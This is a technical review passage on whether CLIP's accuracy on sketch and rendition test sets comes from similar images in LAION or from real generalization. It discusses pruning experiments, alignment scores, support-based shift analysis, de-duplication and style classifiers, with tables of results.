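The missed copies matter more here, because they mean that the true share of copied sketches could be well above 3%. How much would that change? Copied sketches get up to 69% accuracy, and the LAION-400M model scores 49.39% on the whole of ImageNet-Sketch, so the 1,553 detected copies add about 0.6 points to its score. If there were ten times as many, all with 69% accuracy, they would add less than 9 points. The model is more than 35 points above the ImageNet trend, so even a very poor detector leaves most of the advantage unexplained by near-copies. (The copies in such challenges are also more heavily altered than the typical resized picture on the web, so a factor of ten is probably generous.)

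### Similarity and accuracy

The 69% figure comes from a plot of accuracy against nearest-neighbour similarity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped test images into similarity intervals 0.05 wide and computed the accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP within each. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose from 35% for sketches with a similarity of about 0.38 to 69% for those with a similarity close to 1. Accuracy also rose with similarity on the other ImageNet test sets and on two unrelated tasks, telling men from women in photographs of celebrities and telling land birds from waterbirds.

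CLIP still gets about three in ten sketches wrong when its training data contain practically the same sketch, so the presence of an image doesn't guarantee that the model learned its class. The caption may never have named the object. On sketches without close neighbours, CLIP's accuracy is 35%, more than double the 14% that the ImageNet trend predicts for sketches in general, so it keeps much of its advantage there. This doesn't favour generalization over coverage as the explanation, though, because the training data still contain millions of less similar drawings.

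The slope could arise even if having similar images in the training set had no effect. A clean, typical drawing of a dog resembles many other drawings of dogs and would be easy for almost any classifier, while a heavily shaded dog seen from behind resembles little else on the web and would be hard. A subject's popularity is another confounder. The web has more sketches of dogs than of chitons, so dog sketches tend to have closer neighbours, but CLIP has also trained on far more photographs and captions of dogs.

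A network trained only on ImageNet would be a useful control. If its accuracy on sketches rose just as steeply with their similarity to LAION, the slope would have to reflect difficulty, since that network never trained on LAION. A more direct test is to remove the training images that resemble the test images and retrain CLIP, which changes the test images' nearest neighbours without changing how difficult the test images are.

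### A CLIP model as the judge of CLIP's data

Using one CLIP model to measure similarity and another to measure accuracy is also somewhat circular. Suppose both models represent a certain kind of drawing badly. The first may place such a drawing far from everything else, giving it a low similarity score, and the second will misclassify it. Measured similarity would then correlate with accuracy even if LAION contained many drawings of that kind.

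Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their choice of embedding by recomputing similarities with ViT-L-14, a much larger network. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.93 for ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-V2, 0.90 for ImageNet-R, 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch, 0.86 for ImageNet-A and 0.80 for ObjectNet. This is good evidence that network size matters little, but much weaker evidence that the two networks don't miss the same similarities, because ViT-L-14 is also a CLIP model, trained on LAION-400M. The check also used neighbours in ImageNet's training set, which has very few drawings, whereas the disputed neighbours are the drawings in LAION. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that they found every highly similar image.

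High rank correlations don't justify a fixed cut-off either. Two embeddings can rank image pairs in the same order but assign them quite different distances, so a distance of 0.05 may indicate a cropped copy in one and two dogs of the same breed in the other. *CuraWeb* (2026) found this problem in text embeddings, where the same threshold corresponded to very different degrees of similarity in different models. A network trained on images without captions would have provided a more independent second measure of similarity.

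Even with a perfect embedding of this sort, nearest-neighbour similarity would still combine content and style into a single number. An image with a similarity of 0.7 to the Labrador sketch might be a photograph of a Labrador in the same pose or a pencil sketch of a poodle. This is harmless for finding near-copies, which match in both content and style. But the dispute between coverage and generalization is largely about images like the poodle sketch, which match in style but not content. No cut-off on $s(t)$ will separate all the sketches from the photographs, so doing that requires a classifier trained to recognise style regardless of content.

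### Alignment with the class name

Image similarity also ignores what the model learned about the neighbours. A training image may match a test image almost perfectly and have a useless caption, such as a file name. Teterwak and colleagues therefore compare the test image with the name of its class instead of with other images. Their alignment score is

$$a(t,c) = \frac{e_I(t)\cdot e_T(c)}{\lVert e_I(t)\rVert\,\lVert e_T(c)\rVert},$$

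where $e_I(t)$ is the image's embedding and $e_T(c)$ is the embedding of a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" that names the correct class $c$.

They wanted to predict the effect of training CLIP further, which is called fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a LAION-trained CLIP on labelled images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested it on a domain they had left out, such as sketches. They did this with five collections, including DomainNet and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures. They computed alignment before fine-tuning and accuracy after it. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the lowest alignment scores and nearly perfect for the highest.

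To turn the score into a benchmark, they first dropped images scoring below 0.15, many of which were mislabeled, and images scoring above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text that CLIP can read. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy begins to climb, and called the upper group "in-pretraining" and the lower group "out-of-pretraining". The table gives average accuracy (%) over the five collections. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state.

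| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 30.9 |
| CLIPood, test domain left out | 84.7 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 15.2 |

Image similarity separated easy images from hard ones much less well than alignment did. Dividing the images at a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.86 gave accuracies that differed by about 6 points on average, and in one collection the less similar images were easier. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the size of the difference depends on the threshold. In PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the out-of-pretraining group has only about 11% of the images, and a small group of the hardest cases will always have low accuracy. But accuracy also rises much more steeply with alignment than with image similarity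 when plotted over the full range of scores.

Similarity predicts accuracy better when the similar training images have the right labels. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy correlated strongly with a test image's similarity to the fine-tuning images, which use the same class names as the test set. This supports the idea that a similar training image helps mainly if the model learned to connect it with the right word.

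The alignment score is problematic because it is almost a measure of accuracy. CLIP chooses a class by comparing cosine similarities, and the score is the similarity for the correct class, without the comparison to other classes. It is therefore unsurprising that CLIP's accuracy differs by 31 points between the two groups before any fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues also tried the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class, which does account for the other classes. This predicted accuracy too, but they preferred alignment because its values are more comparable between datasets.

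Fine-tuning repairs few of the original errors. On PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 errors in the out-of-pretraining group (39%) and 70 of 211 in the in-pretraining group (33%). CLIP had a higher error rate on the poorly aligned images in this collection, but those errors were no harder to repair than the others.

Some of the gap has nothing to do with pretraining. A model trained on the test domain itself was still 15 points worse on the poorly aligned images, which suggests they are harder in general. In most of the datasets, images with low alignment scores tend to show the labelled object smaller. Wrong labels also contribute. Hand checks of images scoring from 0.15 to 0.20, all of which are in the out-of-pretraining group, found that 11% of DomainNet's labels and 23% of TerraIncognita's were wrong. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2, a network pretrained without text, its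 accuracy on OfficeHome also fell from 87.4% to 58.9% between the two groups, even though a CLIP model had defined them. The researchers attribute this to DINOv2 and CLIP having similar web data, but harder images would also produce this drop.

The labels "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" are therefore misleading if taken literally, because the paper makes no assumption about how alignment arose. A sketch that CLIP recognizes by generalizing from photographs would count as in-pretraining even if the training data had no sketches. A sketch with an exact copy in LAION could count as out-of-pretraining if the copy's caption was useless. The score helps predict which images a fine-tuned CLIP will get wrong, but it can't be used to tell whether alignment came from coverage or generalization.

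### Inside or outside the support of the data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, use probability instead of distance. They call a shift in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the reference data, which in their experiments are the fine-tuning data. For example, if 90% of cats in the reference photographs are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, a test with these proportions reversed is harder but contains nothing new. A shift is out-of-support if some test inputs could not reasonably have come from the reference data, such as night-time photographs when all the reference photographs were taken during the day.

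They argue that pretraining helps only with out-of-support shifts, and prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Let $W_{\text{ref}}$ be the set of directions in which the reference inputs vary, and let training start from weights $w_{\text{init}}$. With a suitable step size, gradient descent ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

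The first term depends only on the reference data. The second is the part of the initial weights outside $W_{\text{ref}}$, and training does not change it. If all the reference images were grey, for example, fine-tuning could not change how the classifier responds to colour, so its behaviour on coloured test images would partly reflect its pretraining.

To apply the distinction to real images, they trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of a shifted test set and converted its output into a ratio of probabilities:

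$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref}\mid x)}{p(\text{shift}\mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}.$$

They put an image in the out-of-support group if the ratio was below 0.2, meaning that it was more than five times as likely under the shifted distribution as under ImageNet's. They then tested 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was substantially higher in the out-of-support groups than in the in-support groups. On the full ImageNet-V2 test set, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.8 points. With artificial shifts, pretraining likewise helped when the test images were upside down or had a colour tint missing from the reference data, but not when a tint that had matched the class during fine-tuning became random at test time.

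This rules out that web-scale pretraining makes a model robust to every kind of distribution shift. It doesn't show that the models generalize to new kinds of image, because "outside the support" here means outside ImageNet. Many of the pretrained models had already trained on web images, and a web dataset such as LAION could easily include sketches that fall outside ImageNet's support. In the formula, $w_{\text{init}}$ contains whatever the model learned in pretraining, including anything it learned from drawings.

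The method also assigned fewer than 50 ObjectNet images to the in-support group, which is unexpected because ObjectNet, like ImageNet, consists of photographs. A classifier trained to separate two datasets can use any difference between them, including backgrounds and camera angles. The classifier used here was a fine-tuned CLIP model. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues adopted the method in 2024 to find the renditions in LAION, they trained the classifier on images that people had labelled by style, so the boundary depends on style rather than on which dataset an image came from.

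## Removing close matches to the test images from LAION

Retraining CLIP without the close matches tests whether they cause its high accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024) tried this in two ways. They removed between a quarter and three quarters of LAION-200M according to the images' similarity to a test set. Separately, they removed a much smaller set, only the images that were closer to a test image than any ImageNet image was.

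### Pruning by rank

For the large cuts, Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored every LAION-200M image $x$ by its similarity to the closest image in the test set $T$:

$$r(x) = \max_{t \in T} s(t,x).$$

They then sorted the images by this score. Near-pruning deletes images from the top of the list, far-pruning deletes them from the bottom, and random pruning ignores the order. They used each method to make subsets of 150, 100 and 50 million images. They did the near- and far-pruning separately for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val, which made 15 training sets including the three random subsets, and trained a CLIP model from scratch on each.

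Near-pruning quickly lowered accuracy on the chosen test set, and by more than random pruning did. Far-pruning did not lower accuracy until fewer than 100 million images were left. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch scored 50.2% on it, compared with 48.6% for a model trained on all 200 million. The other 100 million images therefore did not help the model recognise the sketches, and the researchers suspect that they acted more like noise.

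Near-pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R more than near-pruning for ImageNet-Val did. The opposite was true on ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether near-pruning had simply removed better images. Images close to a carefully assembled test set might be sharp and well captioned, and losing them would then hurt a model on any task. The researchers tested the same models on MNIST's handwritten digits and on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, neither of which looks much like ImageNet. In several cases the trend reversed, with near-pruning raising accuracy and far-pruning lowering it, so near-pruning had not removed the images that are best for every task.

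The drop under near-pruning is still hard to interpret. Much of LAION shows none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so deleting the 50 or 100 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch probably removes drawings of dogs and then photographs of dogs. A model trained on few images of dogs of either kind will do badly on sketches of dogs, whether CLIP's robustness comes from coverage or from generalization.

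A comparison with ImageNet fits this reading. When the researchers pruned ImageNet's training set in the same ways and trained ResNet-18 networks on the remaining images, accuracy generally changed less than CLIP's did. Every ImageNet image shows one of the tested classes, so the images left after pruning are still relevant to the test, while those left in LAION may not be.

### A core set of 100 million images

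Since far-pruning was harmless for one test set at a time, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried it for all six together. They deleted the half of LAION-200M that was least similar to any image in ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. This left a core set of 100 million images, a quarter of the nominal size of LAION-400M. The table compares it with larger sets and with another set of the same size, made with the de-duplication method SemDeDup. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers.

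| Training set | Images | ImageNet-Val | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 62.94 | 49.39 | 51.09 |
| LAION-200M | 200 million | 62.12 | 48.61 | 50.67 |
| Core set | 100 million | 62.80 | 49.23 | 50.71 |
| SemDeDup | 100 million | 52.19 | 41.70 | 43.70 |

The core set was chosen using the test images, so it is not a better general-purpose dataset than the SemDeDup one. It is meant only for studying what drives performance on these six tests.

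Removing the 100 million training images least similar to the test sets did not measurably reduce CLIP's performance. This bears on the popular idea that CLIP is robust because web data is so varied. If training on everything from tax forms to galaxies helped CLIP recognise a sketched dog, removing those images should have reduced its performance. Diversity may still matter, but apparently only among images that already have something in common with the test images.

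SemDeDup also lies behind LAION-200M, the starting point for all these experiments. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set out to remove what they call semantic duplicates, which are images with nearly the same content that a search for identical files would miss. The same product photo may appear on several shopping sites with different margins or colours, for example. Their method works as follows:

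1. CLIP's image network turns every image into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into 50,000 groups of similar images.
3. Within each group, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and marks pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates.
4. From each set of duplicates it keeps the one least similar to the centre of the group and deletes the rest, without looking at the captions.

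The grouping saves time. Comparing all pairs among 440 million images would take about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons, and comparing only images in the same group reduces this to about $4.6 \times 10^{12}$.

Abbas and colleagues worked mostly with LAION-440M, a filtered part of a larger LAION collection, and found that half its images had a duplicate at a similarity of 0.97 or more. One group contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Deleting 37% of the images did not lower ImageNet accuracy, and deleting 50% lowered it by less than half a point. Average accuracy on six shifted test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, rose slightly after the 37% cut and was unchanged after the 50% cut. So CLIP's robustness doesn't depend on training on many copies of the same picture.

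Mayilvahanan and colleagues re-implemented the de-duplication method to reduce LAION-400M to LAION-200M. It doesn't decontaminate the data, because it doesn't use the test sets. If LAION-400M has ten copies of a test sketch, one should still be in LAION-200M.

### Deleting whatever is closer than ImageNet

Removing tens of millions of images from a dataset is too imprecise to isolate the effect of close matches. There is also no natural point at which to stop, since similarity is a matter of degree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet to set one. ImageNet-Sketch is generally considered a hard, unfamiliar test for a model trained on ImageNet, so they pruned LAION until it was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

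Each test image $t$ gets its own limit, which is its nearest-neighbour similarity to ImageNet's training set. Write $s_{\text{IN}}(t)$ for this limit. The pruned dataset keeps only the images that respect the limit of every test image:

$$D_{\text{pruned}} = \{\, x \in D : s(t,x) \le s_{\text{IN}}(t) \ \text{ for every } t \in T \,\}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the closest match to the pencil sketch of a Labrador in ImageNet's training set is a photograph of a Labrador, with a similarity of 0.65, and that four LAION images are candidates for deletion. The value of 0.65 is realistic, as similarities between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet cluster around it, while those between ImageNet-Sketch and LAION-400M peak at about 0.8.

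| LAION image | Similarity to the test sketch | Above the limit of 0.65? |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch of a Labrador in a similar pose | 0.86 | Yes, deleted |
| Cartoon of a golden retriever | 0.70 | Yes, deleted |
| Pencil sketch of a poodle | 0.62 | No, kept |
| Photograph of a Labrador on a beach | 0.60 | No, kept |

The rule would still delete the poodle sketch if, for example, one of the poodles in ImageNet-Sketch had a limit of 0.66 and a similarity of 0.80 to it. A pencil sketch of a giraffe is more likely to be kept, because giraffes are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

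After the deletions, the LAION image closest to the Labrador sketch has a similarity of 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of the closest ImageNet image. To make the similarities match exactly, the researchers added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by its class name. The sketch's nearest neighbour is then the same photograph in both datasets. Some test images (2.5% of the sketches and 85% of ImageNet-Val) were closer to ImageNet than to LAION from the start. For these, the nearest neighbour is one of the added photographs, and no LAION images had to be removed.

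### How far accuracy fell

They did this for each of the six test sets separately and then for all six at once, and trained a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) each time. The accuracy columns are in percent, and "V2" and "A" stand for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

| Close matches removed for | Images removed | Val | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 59.70 | 43.99 |
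| ImageNet-Val | 377,340 | 68.62 | 49.58 | 72.74 | 23.47 | 59.47 | 45.08 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 59.52 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 59.60 | 45.08 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 68.85 | 50.25 | 72.44 | 22.99 | 60.05 | 44.43 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 68.79 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 23.19 | 59.84 | 45.33 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 68.75 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 22.70 | 59.37 | 43.73 |
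| All six | 12,352,759 | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 58.61 | 44.39 |

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on it by 5.4 points, and removing those to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set by 3.4. When the researchers removed the matches to all six test sets, the losses grew to 6.1 and 5.0 points. Changes of about a point are probably noise. For example, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by more than a point when they removed a few hundred thousand close matches to ImageNet-V2. The drops on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are much larger than that.

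Close matches therefore do help. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed only 4% of the training images, and removing a random 4% would hardly have mattered, since de-duplication had already removed almost half of LAION and lowered accuracy by less than a point. But the losses from pruning aren't very large compared with CLIP's lead.

The results for ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are less informative because the procedure removed fewer than 0.2% of the training images for each test set. It removed so few because, by this measure, ImageNet is already about as close to these test images as LAION is. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the unpruned CLIP is well ahead of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, and close matches evidently don't account for that lead.

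The table also shows that pruning for ImageNet-Sketch reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R to 69.35%, slightly below the 69.48% after pruning for ImageNet-R itself. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute such effects to an overlap in style between the two test sets. Part of the effect must come from separate cuts deleting some of the same images, since the six cuts add up to 15.1 million images but the combined cut removed only 12.4 million. But it may also be an early sign that individual matches matter less than the overall supply of drawings, so that deleting drawings for one test lowers accuracy on any test made of drawings.

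Adding ImageNet's photographs did not cause the high scores. When the researchers pruned LAION-200M without adding them, accuracy fell from 48.61% to 43.22% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.63% to 68.28% on ImageNet-R.

### The inference from 14% and 44.78%

The paper's central argument rests on comparing the model trained on LAION data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch with ImageNet-trained models. The LAION model scores 68.34% on ImageNet-Val. At that accuracy, the trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the LAION model scores 44.78%, about 31 points higher. Its training set has the same nearest-neighbour similarities to the test sketches as ImageNet does, so it should have scored close to the trend line if those similarities determined robustness.

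The unpruned model was about 36 points above the trend line, so the deletions removed roughly 15% of its advantage. A direct comparison with the ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also shows that much of the advantage remains. That model recognises only 27.58% of the sketches, despite its much higher ordinary accuracy of 77.21%.

This is good evidence that most of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't depend on having training images closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's closest photographs are. Copies, near-copies, and drawings of the same subject in a very similar style therefore can't be the main cause.

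CLIP's weakness as a copy detector matters less here than in the duplicate counts. Those counts used a similarity cut-off of 0.95, and altered copies can easily score below that. The cut-offs here are typically around 0.65, so a copy would escape deletion only if its CLIP embedding were very different from the test image's. Some copies probably did escape, which would make the measured drop too small, but it is hard to see how they could account for the other 31 points.

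The researchers also drew a broader conclusion, but their wording of it varies. On the project page, they write that other properties of the training data must lead CLIP to "learn good representations". The abstract published by the conference has "more generalizable representations" instead. In the slides for their April 2024 talk, they credit "dataset scale and diversity".

The pruning experiment doesn't support that last version. The pruned LAION is about 150 times larger than ImageNet and far more varied, but it also contains far more drawings. The experiment equalized only the similarity of the single nearest neighbour, so any of the other differences could be responsible for the 31 points.

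### Images just outside the limit

Equalising similarity to the nearest neighbour does not control the number of slightly less similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' definition of the gap extends to any number of neighbours, but they used only one for simplicity.

They did count the training images just outside the limits, defined as those whose similarity to the test set is more than 0.9 times the limit. In the example, the poodle sketch and the beach photograph would both qualify, because the threshold is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585.

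| Test set | Pruned LAION-200M | ImageNet's training set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 68 |
| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 61 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 30 |
| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 6 |
| ImageNet-Val | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4 |

The paper's text gives the ratio as 5 to 20, which doesn't match its counts. The ratio is highest for the two rendition sets, where CLIP's advantage is also clearest. The pruned LAION has about 174 images just outside the limit per test sketch, while ImageNet has fewer than three. The pruned LAION still has 8.9 million images in this narrow band, more than the 8.3 million the procedure deleted.

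A smaller share of LAION's images than of ImageNet's lies near the similarity limit. But LAION is so much larger that it still has 8.9 million of these moderately similar images, compared with ImageNet's 131,000, and a network can presumably learn much more from the larger set.

The researchers seem to agree, writing in an appendix that they expect this large and varied set of images near the limit to strongly influence CLIP's performance. This fits poorly with a conclusion about generalizable representations, because it suggests that the pruned model may do well on sketches for the same reason as the unpruned one. Both were trained on many related images, although those left after pruning are slightly less related.

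The counts don't show how many of these images are drawings, since the similarity score mixes style with content. But the limits are loose for drawings. ImageNet has almost no sketches, so the limit for a test sketch usually comes from a photograph of the same kind of object. Any drawing whose CLIP similarity to the test sketch is lower than that photograph's is kept. This includes most drawings of other subjects. In a 2024 follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that more than 11 million clear renditions remained even after the combined pruning.

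A model that learns from these to recognize a new sketch of a Labrador has generalized in the ordinary sense, as any classifier does with an unseen image. It has not generalized from photographs to sketches, which is what the test sets were supposed to measure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who include all five members of the original team, say in the follow-up paper that their new results directly challenge the 2023 paper. The results challenge its interpretation, but its accuracy figures stand, as does the narrower finding that close matches explain only a small part of the advantage.

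The 2023 paper already contained much of this caution. In its discussion section, Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that when the test image was a sketch of a dog, for example, they removed sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of other animals and objects. They leave open whether CLIP could combine what it learned from sketches of cats with what it learned from photographs of dogs. They also say that they did not measure CLIP's true out-of-distribution performance or claim to have done so.

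Measuring domain contamination would have required a classifier that could label every LAION image as inside or outside the test domain with almost no errors, and the researchers doubted that anyone could define the domain well enough to train one. They were unsure whether the sketch domain should include styles of sketch that ImageNet-Sketch lacks, tattoos, or a small drawing on a mug in an otherwise ordinary photograph. For ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fooled one network, they could not say what the domain would be at all.

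## Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

Nobody has settled where the sketch domain ends, so some images, such as those of tattoos and mugs, are hard to classify. An experiment on photographs alone can leave these out, because LAION-200M is large enough to supply many clear photographs even after researchers discard every image they are unsure about. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) labelled a sample by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran them over all 200 million images.

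### A rule based on texture

The labels depend on texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine texture, such as fur or wood grain, and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified. A third label, ambiguous, covers images with elements of both or neither, images that are mostly text, and borderline cases. The researchers wrote a handbook for difficult images after studying the existing test sets.

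| Image | Label |
|---|---|
| Photograph with a watermark or added text | Natural |
| Object with a common logo, such as Nike's | Natural |
| Photograph of an object with a distinct drawn logo | Ambiguous |
| Book or film cover with a naturalistic picture | Natural |
| Book or film cover with a stylised picture | Rendition |
| Tattoo with the hand or back clearly visible | Ambiguous |
| Sculpture with real objects around it | Ambiguous |
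| Stylised object on a wall or bedsheet | Rendition |
| Blurry, grainy or low-resolution picture | Depends on how much texture is left |

This rule sorts images by texture, so "natural" in these experiments means "finely textured", which is slightly different from "photographic". A high-quality computer render counts as natural, and a photograph that has lost most of its texture can count as a rendition. Texture is a sensible criterion here because earlier work had found that ImageNet-trained networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape.

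More categories would avoid some of the forced choices. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, sorts image data into many types of photograph and graphic, with separate classes for brand logos and for book and magazine covers. Anyone who wanted to remove all renditions would still have to decide which types count as renditions.

One researcher labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, and then reviewed the labels. The researchers also labelled 1,000 images from each of twelve ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. A rough classifier sped up the work by suggesting a label for each image, and the annotator confirmed or changed the suggestions in batches of 25.

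The rough classifier's suggestions could introduce errors, because it had learned to separate the photographic test sets from the rendition test sets, and datasets differ in more than style. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that web image collections differ noticeably in resolution, and that classifiers trained to tell them apart seem to make more mistakes where the resolutions overlap. An annotator who spends four seconds on an image could miss a wrong suggestion based on such a cue. As a check, two more researchers relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label agreed with the original for 93% of them. All the annotators had co-written the paper, so this agreement shows that the group applied its rule consistently, but not that outsiders would sort the images the same way.

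### Two classifiers with strict thresholds

The researchers trained on 13,000 of the LAION images and kept 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing, with 1,000 images of each label in both. They judged a classifier by two numbers. For renditions, these are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{renditions selected}}{\text{all images selected}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{renditions selected}}{\text{all renditions}}.$$

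A classifier gives each image a confidence score, and a stricter threshold on that score usually raises precision and lowers recall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted clean datasets, so they set each threshold to reach 98% precision on the validation images. They then chose the classifier with the highest recall, to discard as few images as possible.

They compared four methods, all based on a CLIP model (ViT-L/14) trained on about two billion LAION pairs:

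- Fine-tuning adds an output for each of the three labels and trains the image network further on the hand-labelled images.
- The density-ratio method is the one Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to separate ImageNet from shifted test sets, retrained here on the style labels.
- Contrastive Style Descriptors, which Somepalli and colleagues developed in 2024, use an embedding trained to capture style and look up the labels of an image's nearest neighbours.
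- The simplest method compares an image's embedding with the average embedding for each label.

The table gives the best validation recall of each method at 98% precision, in percent.

| Method | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41 | 27 |
| Density ratio | 8 | 35 |
| Contrastive Style Descriptors | 26 | 26 |
| Average embedding | 35 | 11 |

No method was best at both tasks, so the fine-tuned model selected natural images and the density-ratio model selected renditions. If their labels for an image conflicted, or neither model was confident enough, the image went into the ambiguous group. This produced LAION-Natural, with 56.7 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 15.7 million. That left 127 million images, or 64% of LAION-200M, in neither dataset.

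On the held-out test images, the rendition classifier's precision stayed at 98%, with a recall of 41%. The natural-image classifier's precision fell to 95%, with a recall of 44%. Scoring both classifiers against the majority labels of the three annotators changed these figures by at most three percentage points.

### The composition of LAION and ImageNet

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran the classifiers at their default thresholds, where validation precision is 79% for natural images and 77% for renditions. The strict thresholds are meant to give a lower bound on each domain, and the default thresholds are meant to give a more balanced estimate. The last dataset in the table is LAION-200M after the close matches to all six ImageNet test sets were removed in the 2023 experiment. All figures are percentages of the dataset.

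| Training set | Thresholds | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | Default | 60.7 | 25.4 | 13.9 |
| LAION-200M | Strict | 28.4 | 63.7 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | Default | 89.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | Strict | 36.0 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| LAION-200M, close matches removed | Default | 63.0 | 25.2 | 11.8 |
| LAION-200M, close matches removed | Strict | 29.6 | 64.0 | 6.4 |

The ambiguous group in LAION more than doubles under the strict thresholds. About half of the images in this larger group count as natural under the default thresholds, and most of those are probably ordinary photographs that narrowly missed the strict cutoff. The 64% therefore probably overstates the share of LAION that mixes photography and drawing.

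The true share of renditions may be higher than even 13.9%. The strict classifier finds only about 41% of renditions, so the 7.9% it finds suggests a true share of about 19%. The annotator labeled even more of the sample as renditions, 4,978 of the 19,000 LAION images, or 26%. If the sample was as random as the paper says, LAION-200M contains around 50 million renditions, three times as many as LAION-Rendition.

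ImageNet's 0.4% is less reliable as a lower bound, because the classifier's precision depends on how common renditions are. On the LAION test images, the strict classifier wrongly selected roughly 8 of the 2,000 that were not renditions, which is also 0.4%. At that rate, a dataset with no renditions would appear to contain 0.4%, though clear photographs probably cause fewer errors than the ambiguous images in that test. The hand labels are better evidence that ImageNet does contain some renditions, since 16 of 1,000 validation images were labeled as such.

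The 2023 deletions removed only about a quarter (3.8 million) of the images that the strict classifier labels as renditions. Even at the default thresholds, fewer than half of the deleted images were renditions, and the rest were photographs and ambiguous images.

### Mixed test sets and their cleaned versions

The test sets were not pure either. The table shows how the annotators labelled 1,000 images from each, in percent, and how many images remained after Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the set. They kept only images that passed the strict natural threshold in the photographic test sets, and only images that passed the strict rendition threshold in the rendition test sets.

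| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous | Images after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 93.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 17,864 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 3,604 |
| ImageNet-A | 97.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3,244 |
| ObjectNet | 91.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9,347 |
| DomainNet-Real | 83.6 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 60,148 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.2 | 85.9 | 11.9 | 15,847 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9 | 93.7 | 1.4 | 34,564 |
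| DomainNet-Sketch | 2.4 | 94.2 | 3.4 | 48,974 |
| DomainNet-Clipart | 4.8 | 93.3 | 1.9 | 30,536 |
| DomainNet-Painting | 10.1 | 79.5 | 10.4 | 36,020 |
| DomainNet-Infograph | 13.4 | 72.0 | 14.6 | 14,957 |
| DomainNet-Quickdraw | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 59,353 |

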